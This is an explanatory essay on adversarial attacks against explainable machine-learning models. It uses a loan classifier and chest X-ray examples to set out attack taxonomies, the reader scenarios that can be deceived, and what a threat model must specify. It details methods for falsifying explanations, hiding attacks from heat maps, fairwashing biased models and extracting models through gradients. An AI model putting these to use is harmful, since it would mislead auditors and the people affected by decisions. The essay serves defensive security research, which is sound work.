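# Adversarial attacks on explainable machine-learning models: what a sound threat model requires

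## Explanations, adversarial attacks and threat models

An explainable machine-learning model outputs reasons along with its predictions. A bank's model might reject a loan application and give existing debt as the main reason. A hospital's model might classify a scan as malignant and highlight the region that led to that classification. People use these reasons to contest decisions, debug models or audit them for discrimination. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system misbehave, and an attacker can target an explainable model's predictions, its reasons or both.

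Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, trace adversarial work on predictions back to 2004. The earliest attack on explanations in their survey is an input attack that Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019. Here, an explanation attack means any deliberate manipulation intended to change the explanation or keep it looking normal. Judging such an attack, or a defence against it, requires a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits.

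### A loan model and its explanations

Suppose a lender trains a classifier f on its past loans. An application x is a list of numbers, and f(x) is the prediction, approve or reject. An explanation function g takes the model and the application and returns g(f, x), the reasons for that prediction. This notation comes from Baniecki and Biecek. An attacker could alter the explanation the applicant reads by changing x, f or g.

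A simple invented model scores applications on three features, income, debt and job tenure, each scaled from 0 to 1. The score is 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × job tenure, and the model approves any application that scores above zero. One applicant has income 0.5, debt 0.5 and tenure 0.4, so the model scores the application −0.1 and rejects it. The average applicant has income 0.6, debt 0.4 and tenure 0.4, and scores 0.4.

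A gradient map gives each feature the rate at which the model's score changes as that feature increases, written g(f, x) = ∇f(x), where f is the score, not the yes-or-no label. For the loan model, the gradient is 2 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for tenure, and it is the same for every applicant because the model is linear. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, sometimes sharply. For an image, the method gives one number per pixel, which software displays as a heat map.

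LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the application, scores each one with f, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients become the feature scores. LIME doesn't use the parameters of f, so it works on any model that can be queried.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who jointly produced it. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. SHAP reveals the applicant's features one at a time, fills in the rest from other applicants' data, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's share is its average effect over every possible order. For the rejected applicant, the shares are −0.2 for income, −0.3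 for debt and 0 for tenure. They add up to −0.5, the difference between the applicant's score of −0.1 and the average of 0.4. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that practical versions usually approximate the shares.

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, the kind used to process images, so the loan form can't serve as the example here. The lender might also use such a network to check scanned payslips for forgery. A late layer of the network produces a stack of coarse grids, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the "forged" score responds to each grid, adds the grids together using those responses as weights, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the scan as a heat map.

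All four methods produce feature attributions, which score each input feature's contribution to the prediction. Other explanations take the form of counterfactuals, similar examples, rules, concepts or text. The four methods can disagree even without an attacker. The gradient gives job tenure a 1 and SHAP gives it a 0, and both scores are correct for the same model. Raising tenure would help, but this applicant's tenure is average and so explains none of the gap. A difference between two explanations is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless both use the same method and settings.

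The scores so far are local, meaning that they concern one application. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. Baniecki and Biecek construct one simply by adding up the absolute values of the local attributions for each feature over many inputs. The applicant wants a local explanation, while an auditor who asks whether the lender's model relies on postcode wants a global one. The totals would show how heavily the model relies on postcode, but not which applicants benefit, because the signs are gone.

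Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to the person who reads it and acts on it. If the model had relied on postcode, a letter that gave debt as the reason would be plausible but unfaithful. A letter reporting that the model penalises forms typed in capitals might be faithful, but few applicants would believe it. Checking whether explanations seem sensible tests only their plausibility. Baniecki and Biecek cite randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which showed that visual inspection alone can favour methods that people merely find compelling.

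### The ordinary adversarial example, and a person who reads the output

Suppose the rejected applicant lowers the debt figure on the form from 0.50 to 0.46 but is no more likely to repay than before. The score rises to 0.02 and the model approves the application. This is an adversarial example, a small change to the input that alters the prediction. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives two conditions in the usual definition: people do not notice the change, so the input's true class stays the same, and the class that the model predicts changes. In a photograph, the altered pixels can be literally invisible. The digits on a loan form are visible, so "small" there has to mean something like too small to prompt a question.

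The definition requires human judgement only of the input. To show this, Vadillo and colleagues write h(x) for the class a person would assign and y for the true class. Before an ordinary attack, the model and the person both classify the input correctly, f(x) = h(x) = y. Afterwards, only the model is wrong, f(x) ≠ h(x) = y. But a person who can see f(x) will notice the disagreement and may be able to overrule the model. In their example, an altered traffic sign causes harm only if the driver fails to take the wheel in time.

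An explanation gives the loan officer something to check besides the decision. The SHAP scores for the altered loan application are −0.2 for income, −0.18 for debt and 0 for tenure, so the officer sees an approval with no feature in its favour. An officer who understands SHAP will read this as a marginal case, below average but still high enough to approve, while one who doesn't may see a contradiction. Either might set the application aside for review, even though the attack succeeded by the ordinary definition when the score passed zero.

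The definition also leaves out harm done without changing the prediction f(x). Vadillo and colleagues point out that an applicant who is correctly rejected but given false reasons will try to fix the wrong problem. An explanation can also help an attacker who does change the prediction, because an explanation that fits the wrong label may persuade an expert who would have doubted the label alone. These arguments are conceptual, and how easily a given explanation misleads people has to be tested empirically. Vadillo and colleagues accept that an attacker only needs to change the output class when nobody reviews the decision, as in bulk content filtering.

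### The parts of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard vocabulary. It first separates attacks by stage. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, while evasion attacks use adversarial examples, which are altered inputs to a finished model.

The taxonomy sorts attackers' goals into three kinds of security violation. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system reliably. An integrity violation makes the system misperform in the way the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Neither the taxonomy's index of attacks nor its glossary has an entry for attacks on explanations. The main text defines an integrity violation in terms of the *predictions* the attacker wants,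 which would exclude an attacker who falsifies only the explanations. The glossary's definition refers to "outputs or predictions", which covers false explanations. The broader reading is the sensible one, but a threat model should state the attacker's goal explicitly rather than rely on the category name.

For the attacker's powers in predictive systems, the taxonomy lists six capabilities. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

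| Capability in Vassilev and colleagues | What it would mean for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker adds or edits past loan records before training |
| Model control | The attacker alters the model's parameters |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters applications that reach the finished model |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker can plant records but cannot choose whether they read "repaid" or "defaulted" |
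| Source code control | The attacker alters the training code or a library it calls |
| Query access | The attacker submits applications and sees the predictions |

None of the six explicitly covers explanations. Tampering with the code that computes SHAP scores comes closest to source code control, though that is defined in terms of the learning algorithm. Older threat models were broader. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) follows an earlier scheme by Papernot and colleagues that treats the whole pipeline as the target and counts tampering with the model's output as a separate attack surface. Attacks on explanations are easier to group by three levels of access. Input manipulation alters the input, model manipulation alters the model, and system manipulation alters the whole pipeline that produces predictions and explanations.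 A loan applicant can usually manage only the first. The lender can do all three, which matters a good deal when the lender has something to hide.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box knowledge includes any defence in place, so the definition covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

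The label "black-box" is ambiguous when a service returns explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematization of privacy attacks that use explanations, observes that the term can describe both a service that returns only a label and one that hides its parameters but returns a full gradient with every answer, which reveals far more. It recommends reporting what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the interface discloses. An attacker who targets explanations may also need to know which explanation method the lender uses and with what settings. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues), which covers the literature up to March 2024, found that most published attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the explanation method. These attacks show what a strong insider could do, but they are much weaker evidence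 of what an applicant with a web form could do.

The NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for limits on the attacker, and papers often state them only partly. These limits include how far the attacker may change an input, how many queries they may send before someone notices, and what must stay the same for the attack to escape detection. On a loan form, for example, monthly income must match annual income, and both must match the payslip.

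### Attacks on explanations and attacks that use them

Pachl and colleagues divide the field into attacks on explanations, which try to control the explanation, and attacks that use explanations as a source of information for attacking something else. In the second kind, the attacker may not mind if the explanation is accurate.

Oksuz and colleagues cover the privacy side of the second kind in 25 studies: 13 on copying a model, nine on inferring whether a record was in the training data, and four on reconstructing private inputs or attributes, with one study counted twice. In the loan model, a single gradient explanation, (2, −3, 1), reveals the model's weights. Milli and colleagues copied a small handwritten-digit network to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for labels alone. Membership inference has worked less consistently. Using the distance from a record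 to its counterfactual, Pawelczyk and colleagues identified 5.13% of training members at a 1% false-positive rate in one configuration on home-equity credit data, but several configurations on other datasets stayed close to chance. Luo and colleagues reconstructed customers' private features from their Shapley reports, an attack that can also affect customers who were not in the training data. An attacker can obtain an explanation in five ways: the service returns it, the attacker derives it from predictions, someone else's report leaks, an insider has access, or the owner publishes a global explanation. No single defence blocks all five, and switching off the explanation service leaves at least the second available. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies changed the attack algorithm along with the explanation, so the reported gains do not all come from the explanation.

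Attacks on explanations need a different specification, because their success depends on what a recipient sees and believes as well as on what a model computes. For the lender, a threat model would have to answer these questions:

1. What must the attack change, the decision, the reasons or both, and who gains from it?
2. Who reads the explanation, and what would deceive that particular reader?
3. If the attacker can touch only the application, how large a change is allowed, and what must stay fixed?
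4. If the attacker controls the model, the training data or the explanation code, which of them, and at what stage?
5. What measurement would show that the attack succeeded?
6. What does a proposed defence guarantee, and over which pairs of inputs?
7. Has anyone attacked that defence with full knowledge of it, and on terms that permit comparison with other results?
8. Which of these answers change when the explanation is a counterfactual, an example, a concept or a text?

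## What the attack must change, and who gains from it

An attacker can alter, preserve or ignore each output of an explainable model. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) combines these choices into four types of attack.

| Type of attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Alter | Ignore |
| Explanation-preserving | Alter | Preserve |
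| Prediction-preserving | Preserve | Alter |
| Dual | Alter | Alter |

The prediction-only attack is the ordinary adversarial example, in which the explanation may also change, but only as a side effect. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano illustrate this in *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (2025) with a chest X-ray that a neural network had correctly classified as Covid-19. An ordinary attack changed the output to "normal" and shifted the Grad-CAM heat map to the centre and right edge of the image, mostly onto areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another attack, which also penalised changes to the heat map, produced the same false label but kept the original map. This is only one image, and Vadillo and colleagues note that an ordinary attack does not always disturb the explanation.

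### The objectives as formulas

Let x̃ be the input after the attack, and let f̃ and g̃ be the functions that then produce the prediction and the explanation. If the attacker can alter only the input, f̃ and g̃ are the original f and g. With g(x) short for g(f, x), and d for a distance between two explanations, the attacker in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme tries to minimise one of these sums:

- Explanation-preserving: att_f(f̃(x̃)) + d(g(x), g̃(x̃))
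- Prediction-preserving: L(f̃(x̃)) + att_g(g̃(x̃))
- Dual: att_f(f̃(x̃)) + att_g(g̃(x̃))

The term att_f is small when the prediction is the one the attacker wants, and att_g is small when the explanation is the one the attacker wants. L is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label the attacker wants to keep.

Sometimes an attack cannot change the decision and keep exactly the same explanation. The rejected applicant's SHAP shares add up to −0.5, which is the applicant's score of −0.1 minus the average score of 0.4. An approved application needs a score above zero, so its shares must add up to more than −0.4. No approved application can therefore have the original explanation.

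The attacker can only keep the explanation close to the original, and what counts as close depends on the distance measure. Lowering the debt figure from 0.50 to 0.46 makes income the largest negative factor in place of debt. An applicant who instead raises income to 0.53 and lowers debt to 0.48 gets the same score, 0.02, but debt remains the largest negative factor, with a share of −0.24 compared with −0.14 for income. The absolute changes in the shares add up to 0.12 in both cases, but only the second preserves the ranking. A threat model that requires the attacker to preserve the explanation therefore has to specify a distance measure and a tolerance.

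Vadillo and colleagues use a weighted version of the sum, (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × explanation loss, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the prediction loss counts, and at λ = 1 only the explanation loss counts. The sum can guide the search for an attack but can't define success, because the total can be low even when the attack fails on one of the two terms. Vadillo and colleagues list separate conditions for success: the altered input must receive the target label and the target explanation, and must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

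The table has no row for preserving both outputs, which Noppel and Wressnegger say is not an attack. They cite another paper for this and give no argument, but the reason is that an attacker can keep both outputs unchanged by doing nothing. Attacks that copy a model or extract private data can also leave both outputs unchanged, but they use explanations without falsifying them.

An attack's goal has to specify which inputs it covers and which honest output serves as the comparison. Otherwise, some attacks can seem to change no output. For example, someone might replace a model with one that behaves identically on ordinary applications but misbehaves on any that contain a secret trigger. The attack concerns the triggered applications, where an output does change. Or a borrower whose debts have doubled since last year might want the same approval, with the same reasons, as last year. This attack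 changes the prediction because an honest application would now be rejected.

### Adding a person's judgement

Noppel and Wressnegger compare an attacked output with the output the system would otherwise have given, whereas Vadillo and colleagues compare it with the true class y and with a person's judgement. That judgement includes the person's answer h(x) and the explanation they would give, A_h(x). The model's explanation is A_f(x). A_f ≈ A_h means that the two explanations agree, and A_f ~ y means that the model's explanation gives reasons characteristic of class y. The symbols ≉ and ≁ mean the opposite. Unless they specify otherwise, Vadillo and colleagues assume that both the person and the model before the attack classify the input correctly and for suitable reasons.

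The cases below assume that the loan applicant really is unlikely to repay and that the loan officer would reject the application because of high debt and low income.

| Case | Conditions after the attack | Decision and reason shown | What is wrong | Type in Noppel and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | f(x) = y, A_f ≉ A_h | Rejected: high income | The reason is false and would fit an approval | Prediction-preserving |
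| A.1.1 | As A.1, and A_f ~ y | Rejected: too young | The reason could fit a rejection, but the model does not use age | Prediction-preserving |
| A.2.1 | f(x) ≠ y, A_f ≉ A_h, A_f ~ f(x) | Approved: high income | A false reason supports a false decision | Dual |
| A.2.2 | f(x) ≠ y, A_f ≉ A_h, A_f ≁ f(x), A_f ≁ y | Approved: branch that received the form | The reason fits neither decision | Dual |
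| A.3 | f(x) ≠ y, A_f ≈ A_h, A_f ~ y | Approved: high debt, low income | The reasons are right and contradict the decision | Usually explanation-preserving |

A.1.1 is the special case of A.1 in which the explanation is believable, whereas A.1 also includes explanations that would puzzle any reader. Vadillo and colleagues illustrate A.1.1 with nearly the same loan example, in which the model correctly rejects an applicant but the explanation cites the applicant's youth when the real reason is a low salary.

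They regard A.2.1 as the most direct extension of the adversarial example to explainable models, because the explanation supports the model's mistake. The attack can also require a larger change to the input. To get an approval with income as a favourable factor, the loan applicant could raise the income figure from 0.50 to 0.70 and lower debt to 0.45. The score would be 0.45, with shares of +0.2 for income and −0.15 for debt. This is a much larger falsification than lowering the debt figure by 0.04, and a payslip would reveal the false income.

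Vadillo and colleagues describe the A.2.2 explanation as fitting a third class, but the loan model has only two classes, so its explanation must fit neither. In their X-ray example, the label "normal" appears with a heat map that covers everything except the lungs. They expect such attacks to be harder to hide, because the explanation undermines the decision it is meant to support.

A.3 has a similar weakness, because an officer may ask why the lender approved someone with high debt and low income. Vadillo and colleagues suggest using an ambiguous explanation, one that fits both classes. For the loan, a note that "debt and income were the main factors" would work because it omits whether they helped or hurt the application. Heat maps are often ambiguous in this way. In one of their illustrations, a network classifies a photograph of a Great Pyrenees as a Kuvasz, a similar-looking dog, while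 the heat map stays the same and supports either label because it highlights the dog.

An attacker has to choose the explanation and the label together, because the same explanation can be convincing with one label and useless with another. Vadillo and colleagues produced a heat map spread evenly over both lungs, along with the false label "normal". A reader could conclude that the model had checked both lungs and found nothing. With the label "Covid-19", the same map would not show where the disease was.

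Another attack, human error confirmation, targets cases where the model is right and the expert is wrong, f(x) = y ≠ h(x). It makes the model repeat the expert's mistake, so that f(x) = h(x) ≠ y. The attack removes a disagreement between the model and the expert, whereas an ordinary adversarial example creates one. Vadillo and colleagues have difficult medical diagnoses in mind, but the attack could also affect a loan decision. Suppose the officer misreads a payslip and takes a risky applicant for a safe one. The model's rejection would have sent the officer back to the payslip, but the false debt figure turns the rejection into an approval, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

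The definition of human error confirmation doesn't include the explanation, so it belongs in the prediction-only row. If the officer also reads the reasons, the attacker would probably want them to match the officer's own mistaken reasoning, making this a dual attack. Either way, the attacker has to know or guess the expert's mistake in advance, so a threat model should list that knowledge.

### Where the two schemes come apart

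The last column of the table of cases depends on the assumption that the model was initially right, for the right reasons. Even then, A.3 doesn't always match the explanation-preserving type, because it requires an explanation that a person would still accept, which need not be the original one. In another example, Vadillo and colleagues made a network classify a Labrador as a Doberman and support the label with training photographs of Dobermans that also contained a dog like the Labrador. They count this as A.3. The original explanation would have been a set of Labrador photographs, so in Noppel and Wressnegger's terms this is a dual attack.

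A more serious gap is that the notation of Vadillo and colleagues cannot identify fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. A loan officer would have rejected her because of her debt, and the lender has the system report debt as the reason. Then f(x) = y and A_f ≈ A_h, exactly as for a model that works properly. Vadillo and colleagues list the hiding of bias under A.1.1, but A.1.1 requires the model's reasons to differ from the person's. None of their conditions refers to what the model computes, so the notation can express plausibility but not faithfulness.

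Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme correctly classifies this case as a prediction-preserving attack, because the honest explanation would have listed the postcode. But it doesn't record whether the officer would find either explanation strange. A threat model needs to compare the attacked output with both the honest output and what the reader would accept.

### Choosing the new explanation

An attacker who alters the explanation may have a particular replacement in mind or may only want to get rid of the original. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three versions of the term att_g, all of which the attacker tries to minimise:

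- Untargeted: 1 / d(g̃(x̃), g(x))
- Targeted: d(g̃(x̃), r), where r is a fixed target explanation
- Semi-targeted: d(g̃(x̃), μ(g(x), x)), where μ is a rule that turns each honest explanation into its own target

The untargeted term shrinks as the new explanation moves away from the original. A common goal is to push the k most important features down the ranking, in any order. Many explanations satisfy this goal, including some that would look absurd to a reader. An untargeted result shows that the explanation is unstable, but not that an attacker can produce a false explanation of their choice.

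A targeted attack produces the same chosen explanation for every input, such as "too young" for every rejected applicant. A semi-targeted attack changes each explanation according to a rule. Noppel and Wressnegger's examples include inverting a heat map so that the important regions look unimportant, swapping the explanations of two classes, and suppressing the scores in one region while leaving the rest unchanged. For a single input, a semi-targeted attack is the same as a targeted one. The difference matters to an attacker who has to falsify thousands of explanations without making them identical.

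Suppose the lender's model also uses postcode, and a rejected applicant has shares of −0.1 for income, −0.2 for debt and −0.2 for postcode, totalling −0.5. If μ sets the postcode share to zero, the rest add up to only −0.3, and an auditor who knows the applicant's score and the average can see that −0.2 is missing. The lender would have to move the missing amount to another feature, for instance by reporting −0.4 for debt.

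Some target explanations are impossible to produce. Noppel and Wressnegger mention a target that gives every feature a score of zero. In the loan model, a rejected applicant's SHAP shares must add up to −0.4 or less, so they can't all be zero unless someone tampers with the code that computes them. Gradient explanations are even more limited. The loan model's gradient is the same for every applicant, so changing the form can't alter it, although changing the model could. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so it can't produce a target that contains them.

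Other targets are reachable but implausible. A plausible target has to suit the label and the particular input, as well as resemble explanations in general. Noppel and Wressnegger recommend using the unmanipulated explanation of another ordinary input as the target, and say that this guarantees plausibility. But that explanation was plausible for the other input and may not be plausible for this one. For example, a rejected applicant with a secure job would not believe an explanation taken from someone who had just started work.

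### Who profits, and whether there is an easier way

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that researchers who study a set of rules for attackers in a security context should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply, preferably from the real world. The paper allows hypothetical future threats and accepts a rough outline as the minimum. It concerns adversarial examples in general, but this requirement is harder to meet for prediction-preserving attacks, because the attacker gives up the most obvious benefit, a different decision.

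A rejected applicant gains nothing from a false explanation of the rejection, but a rival of the lender or an applicant with a grievance might. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an explanation that attributes a rejection to gender, race or religion could make a model look untrustworthy. The lender has the opposite motive, to make a discriminatory model look fair, and may also have legal reasons to do so. The lender is the most plausible beneficiary because it gains from false explanations and controls the system that produces them.

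It is less clear who would gain from an attack on a medical system. Vadillo and colleagues describe how a false explanation could cause harm, such as by leading to the wrong treatment, but knowing how a patient would be harmed doesn't tell us who would profit. A clinic that earns more from one treatment than another might have a motive. A threat model for such a system should specify a beneficiary like this, or an attacker who simply wants to cause harm.

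Explanation-preserving attacks have a more obvious purpose, which is to avoid detection. An attacker may be able to change a model's prediction by altering a small patch of an image, but a heat map would normally highlight the patch and reveal the attack. Noppel and Wressnegger describe attacks that penalise high heat-map scores in that area so that the patch doesn't stand out. Hiding the patch helps the attacker only if someone checks the heat maps.

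Even an attacker with a strong motive may have an easier way to get the same result. A lender that writes its own rejection letters can put a false reason in them without any optimisation. It can also change the reasons by choosing a convenient comparison group, while leaving the model and the application unchanged and doing the arithmetic correctly. If it compares the rejected applicant with a group whose average income is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the SHAP value for income changes from −0.2 to zero, and income disappears from the reasons.

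These shortcuts stop working when the recipient can check the explanation. An auditor who has the model and runs SHAP with her own settings won't rely on the lender's letters. To deceive her, the lender would have to alter the model itself so that it yields harmless-looking explanations. If the auditor can only query the lender's service, the lender can use a much simpler trick. Noppel and Wressnegger note that someone who controls the whole system can preserve every prediction by continuing to use the original model for predictions. The explanations can then come from somewhere else. Whether a sophisticated attack is justified therefore depends on who runs the explanation method, and on whether they run it on the model itself or through the lender's service.

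Outsiders can also take shortcuts. A loan applicant can leave a debt off the form or forge a payslip without knowing anything about gradients. Someone who wants a hospital's model to classify a diseased lung as healthy could replace the scan with a healthy person's. The model would then give the patient a wrong diagnosis and a faithful explanation of it. Making an imperceptible change to the original scan is worth the trouble only if the hospital would notice the swap, for example by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones.

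Catalogues of published attacks don't show whether anyone has attacked an explanation outside research. The attacks in Noppel and Wressnegger's table come from 30 research papers, and the illustrations by Vadillo and colleagues use image datasets built for research. A real prediction-preserving attack could also go unnoticed for a long time, since the decision would not change and the recipient would rarely have a genuine explanation to compare with the false one. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability without evidence of real attackers, but calling it a practical threat requires identifying someone who would gain from it and explaining why a false letter, a forged payslip or a swapped file would not serve that person just as well.

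## Who reads the explanation and what would deceive them

A false explanation has to convince a particular recipient, and recipients differ in what they can check. A loan applicant knows her income but not how the lender scores it. A loan officer has seen thousands of applications, and an auditor may have the model itself. Vadillo and colleagues sort such situations into eight scenarios, S1 to S8, and list the attacks that could realistically succeed in each. Their scheme covers local explanations and attacks that alter the input, so the attacker can change a loan application or a scan but not the model.

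### The eight scenarios

The table uses the same codes as the loan cases in the previous section. In A.1, the decision is correct but the reason given for it is false, and in A.1.1 that false reason is believable. In A.2, the decision and the reason are both wrong, and the reason either supports the decision (A.2.1) or fits neither class (A.2.2). In A.3, the decision is wrong but the reasons are right.

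| Scenario | Examples | Attacks it admits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: nobody can correct the output or control its effects in time | Autonomous driving, bulk content filtering | Any attack that changes the class | Nobody uses the explanation, so the attacker can ignore it |
| S2: developers debug or validate the model | Any task | A.1.1, A.2, A.2.1, A.3 | A false explanation can hide a bias or justify a mistake |
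| S3: the model's decision outweighs the expert's | Risk of reoffending, credit risk | As for S2 | People still use the explanation, unlike in S1 |
| S4: the user has no expertise | Banking decisions with secret criteria, malware detection | Any attack on the class, the explanation or both | The user has no basis for suspicion |
| S5: the user has medium expertise | Complex medical diagnosis, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 | The user wants clarification, and can check the explanation only against obvious features or the class |
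| S6: the user is expert in some factors only | Image recognition with many related classes | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 | The output and explanation need to be right only where the user has knowledge |
| S7: the user has high expertise | Sentiment analysis, photographs of several objects | A.1.1 and A.3, using ambiguity | The user recognises any clear error |
| S8: the explanation matters more than the class | Predictive maintenance, medical diagnosis, loan approval | A.1, A.2.1 | The user acts on the reason |

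A model's explanations can go unseen while it is in use and still be read later. A passenger in a self-driving car never sees an explanation, but the car's developer may study one after a crash. An attacker who only wants to cause the crash just has to change the model's output, but one who also wants the fault to stay hidden during the investigation has to produce an explanation that misleads the developer.

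To illustrate S6, Vadillo and colleagues describe someone who can tell reptiles from other animals but not one reptile species from another. An attacker could fool this person by changing the predicted species, as long as the label still names a reptile and the explanation still points to reptilian features, but changing "gecko" to "sparrow" would fail.

In S8, the predicted class alone may be of little use. An engineer who learns that a pump will fail next month also needs to know which part to replace. A false reason sends her to the wrong part even though the prediction is correct. A false reason misleads a rejected loan applicant in the same way.

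The scheme dates from 2021, and Vadillo and colleagues changed several details for the 2025 journal version. High expertise was originally S6 and partial expertise S7, but the journal version swaps the numbers, so a threat model that cites either one should name the version. The journal version also gives partial expertise its own list of attacks and extends S2 to systems that people correct interactively by giving their own explanations and feedback. In such a system, a false explanation could lead a well-meaning user to damage the model by correcting a fault it doesn't have.

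### One chest X-ray and three readers

The journal version's largest addition is a set of worked attacks. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano have released the code, which runs on a chest X-ray model and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The X-ray model, COVID-Net, classifies scans as normal, Covid-19 or other pneumonia with 92.6% accuracy. The attacks all start from the Covid-19 scan described in the previous section.

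Suppose a patient with no expertise (S4), a trainee doctor with medium expertise (S5) and a chest radiologist with high expertise (S7) each see the altered scan, the label and the heat map. Vadillo and colleagues produced the first three outputs in the table below, and the fourth is hypothetical. The reactions follow from the requirements of the three scenarios and are not experimental results.

| Output after the attack | Patient | Trainee | Radiologist |
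|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", with everything except the lungs highlighted (A.2.2) | Accepts | Rejects, because the diagnosis should come from the lungs | Rejects |
| "Normal", with both lungs evenly highlighted (A.2.1) | Accepts | May accept | Rejects, because the disease is visible |
| "Covid-19", with only the right half of the original heat map (A.1.1) | Accepts | May accept | Rejects if the left half of the scan clearly shows disease too |
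| "Other pneumonia", with the original heat map (A.3) | Accepts | May accept | May accept if the scan could show either disease |

The trainee can find the lungs and see unusual areas in them, but can't reliably name the disease. Vadillo and colleagues give a similar example from skin cancer, where someone who can't make the diagnosis can still pick out the darker spots. They require a convincing feature attribution to highlight parts of the input that people can perceive and find meaningful, and that are relevant to the class. The trainee knows enough to notice that a heat map outside the lungs is irrelevant, but a map spread evenly over both lungs meets all three requirements although the label is false.

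The one-sided map is dangerous in a different way, because the diagnosis is correct. A trainee who already suspected Covid-19 would find the label reassuring and might judge the extent of the disease from the highlighted half.

The radiologist is much harder to deceive because she would accept fewer pairs of label and explanation. Let Acc(x) be the set of pairs that a given reader would accept for the input x. The attacker changes x to x̃, but the change is too small to see, so the reader would accept the same pairs as before. The attack deceives the reader only if the new label and explanation, (f(x̃), g(x̃)), are a pair in Acc(x). For the patient, this set contains almost every pair. For the trainee, it excludes heat maps that miss the lungs. For a radiologist looking at an unambiguous scan, it contains only the true label with a map that covers the disease, so every attack that changes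 the label fails.

When a scan is ambiguous, the radiologist would accept more combinations of label and heat map. If the shadows could come from Covid-19 or another pneumonia, she would accept either label with the same heat map. The attacker can then choose the label, and the heat map doesn't help her decide which is correct. She may order a laboratory test, so a threat model should specify whether the hospital would do that before treatment begins.

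The argument depends on how Vadillo and colleagues define high expertise. Users with high expertise will by definition realise that an output or explanation is wrong, so they can be deceived only by false outputs that don't look wrong. In 2021 they called ambiguity the only way to convince an expert of a wrong prediction. In 2025 they write that ambiguity can do it, which is the safer claim because real specialists also misread clear scans. In the human error confirmation attack from the previous section, for example, a radiologist who has missed the disease would accept "normal" on a scan that her colleagues find unambiguous.

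#### Ambiguity in everyday photographs

Vadillo and colleagues illustrate S7 with a photograph that contains both a curly-coated retriever and a suit, rather than with their X-ray attacks, because they assume everyone is an expert in everyday objects. The model, a standard image network called ResNet-50, ranks the correct class first for 74.9% of images. One attack changed the label from "curly-coated retriever" to "suit" and moved the heat map to the suit. Another changed the label to "Irish water spaniel", a similar-looking breed, with the heat map on the dog.

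The two attacks rely on different kinds of ambiguity. The label "Irish water spaniel" is false, and a viewer accepts it because she can't tell the breeds apart. The label "suit" is true of the photograph and counts as an error only because the dataset allows one correct answer per image. A viewer who accepts it believes nothing false about the picture, and the attacker has only controlled what she pays attention to.

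In medicine, an attack could mislead a radiologist even if everything it shows her is true. Suppose a scan shows a cracked rib and a small tumour, and a model that can report either would normally report the tumour. An attacker makes it report the fracture and highlight the rib. The radiologist can confirm both the report and the highlighted area, but neither directs her to the tumour. Whether she would still find it depends on how thoroughly she reads the rest of the scan, and her expertise alone doesn't establish that she would.

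The suit example also conflicts with the scheme's list. Vadillo and colleagues classify it as A.2.1, but they list only A.1.1 and A.3 for S7. The list is probably too short, because their description of S7 allows an attacker to highlight a secondary object. Anyone who uses the scheme to rule out attacks on experts should therefore add A.2.1 for inputs with more than one correct answer.

The X-ray examples need some caution as evidence about readers. Vadillo and colleagues say they have no expertise in reading chest X-rays. The dataset has no reference heat maps, so they assumed the model's original explanation was reasonable. They thank two doctors for assessing the medical attacks and validating the claims about them. Their assessment is a useful check on the examples, but two doctors who know they are looking at attacks can't show how often a busy doctor would be deceived.

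### Using the scheme for a real reader

Real tasks often fit several scenarios. Credit decisions appear in S3, where the model overrides the expert, and in S8, where the reasons matter most. Banking with secret criteria is also an example of S4. Vadillo and colleagues accept that scenarios overlap, but they don't say how to combine the lists of attacks.

The overlap arises because the scheme uses one set of numbers for three questions: what the reader knows (S4 to S7), what she uses the explanation for (S2 and S8), and whether anyone can act on a suspicion (S1 and S3). A threat model can address them separately. For the loan officer, it might state that she knows lending but not machine learning, that she uses the reasons to decide which applications to review, and that she can override the model but must justify doing so in writing.

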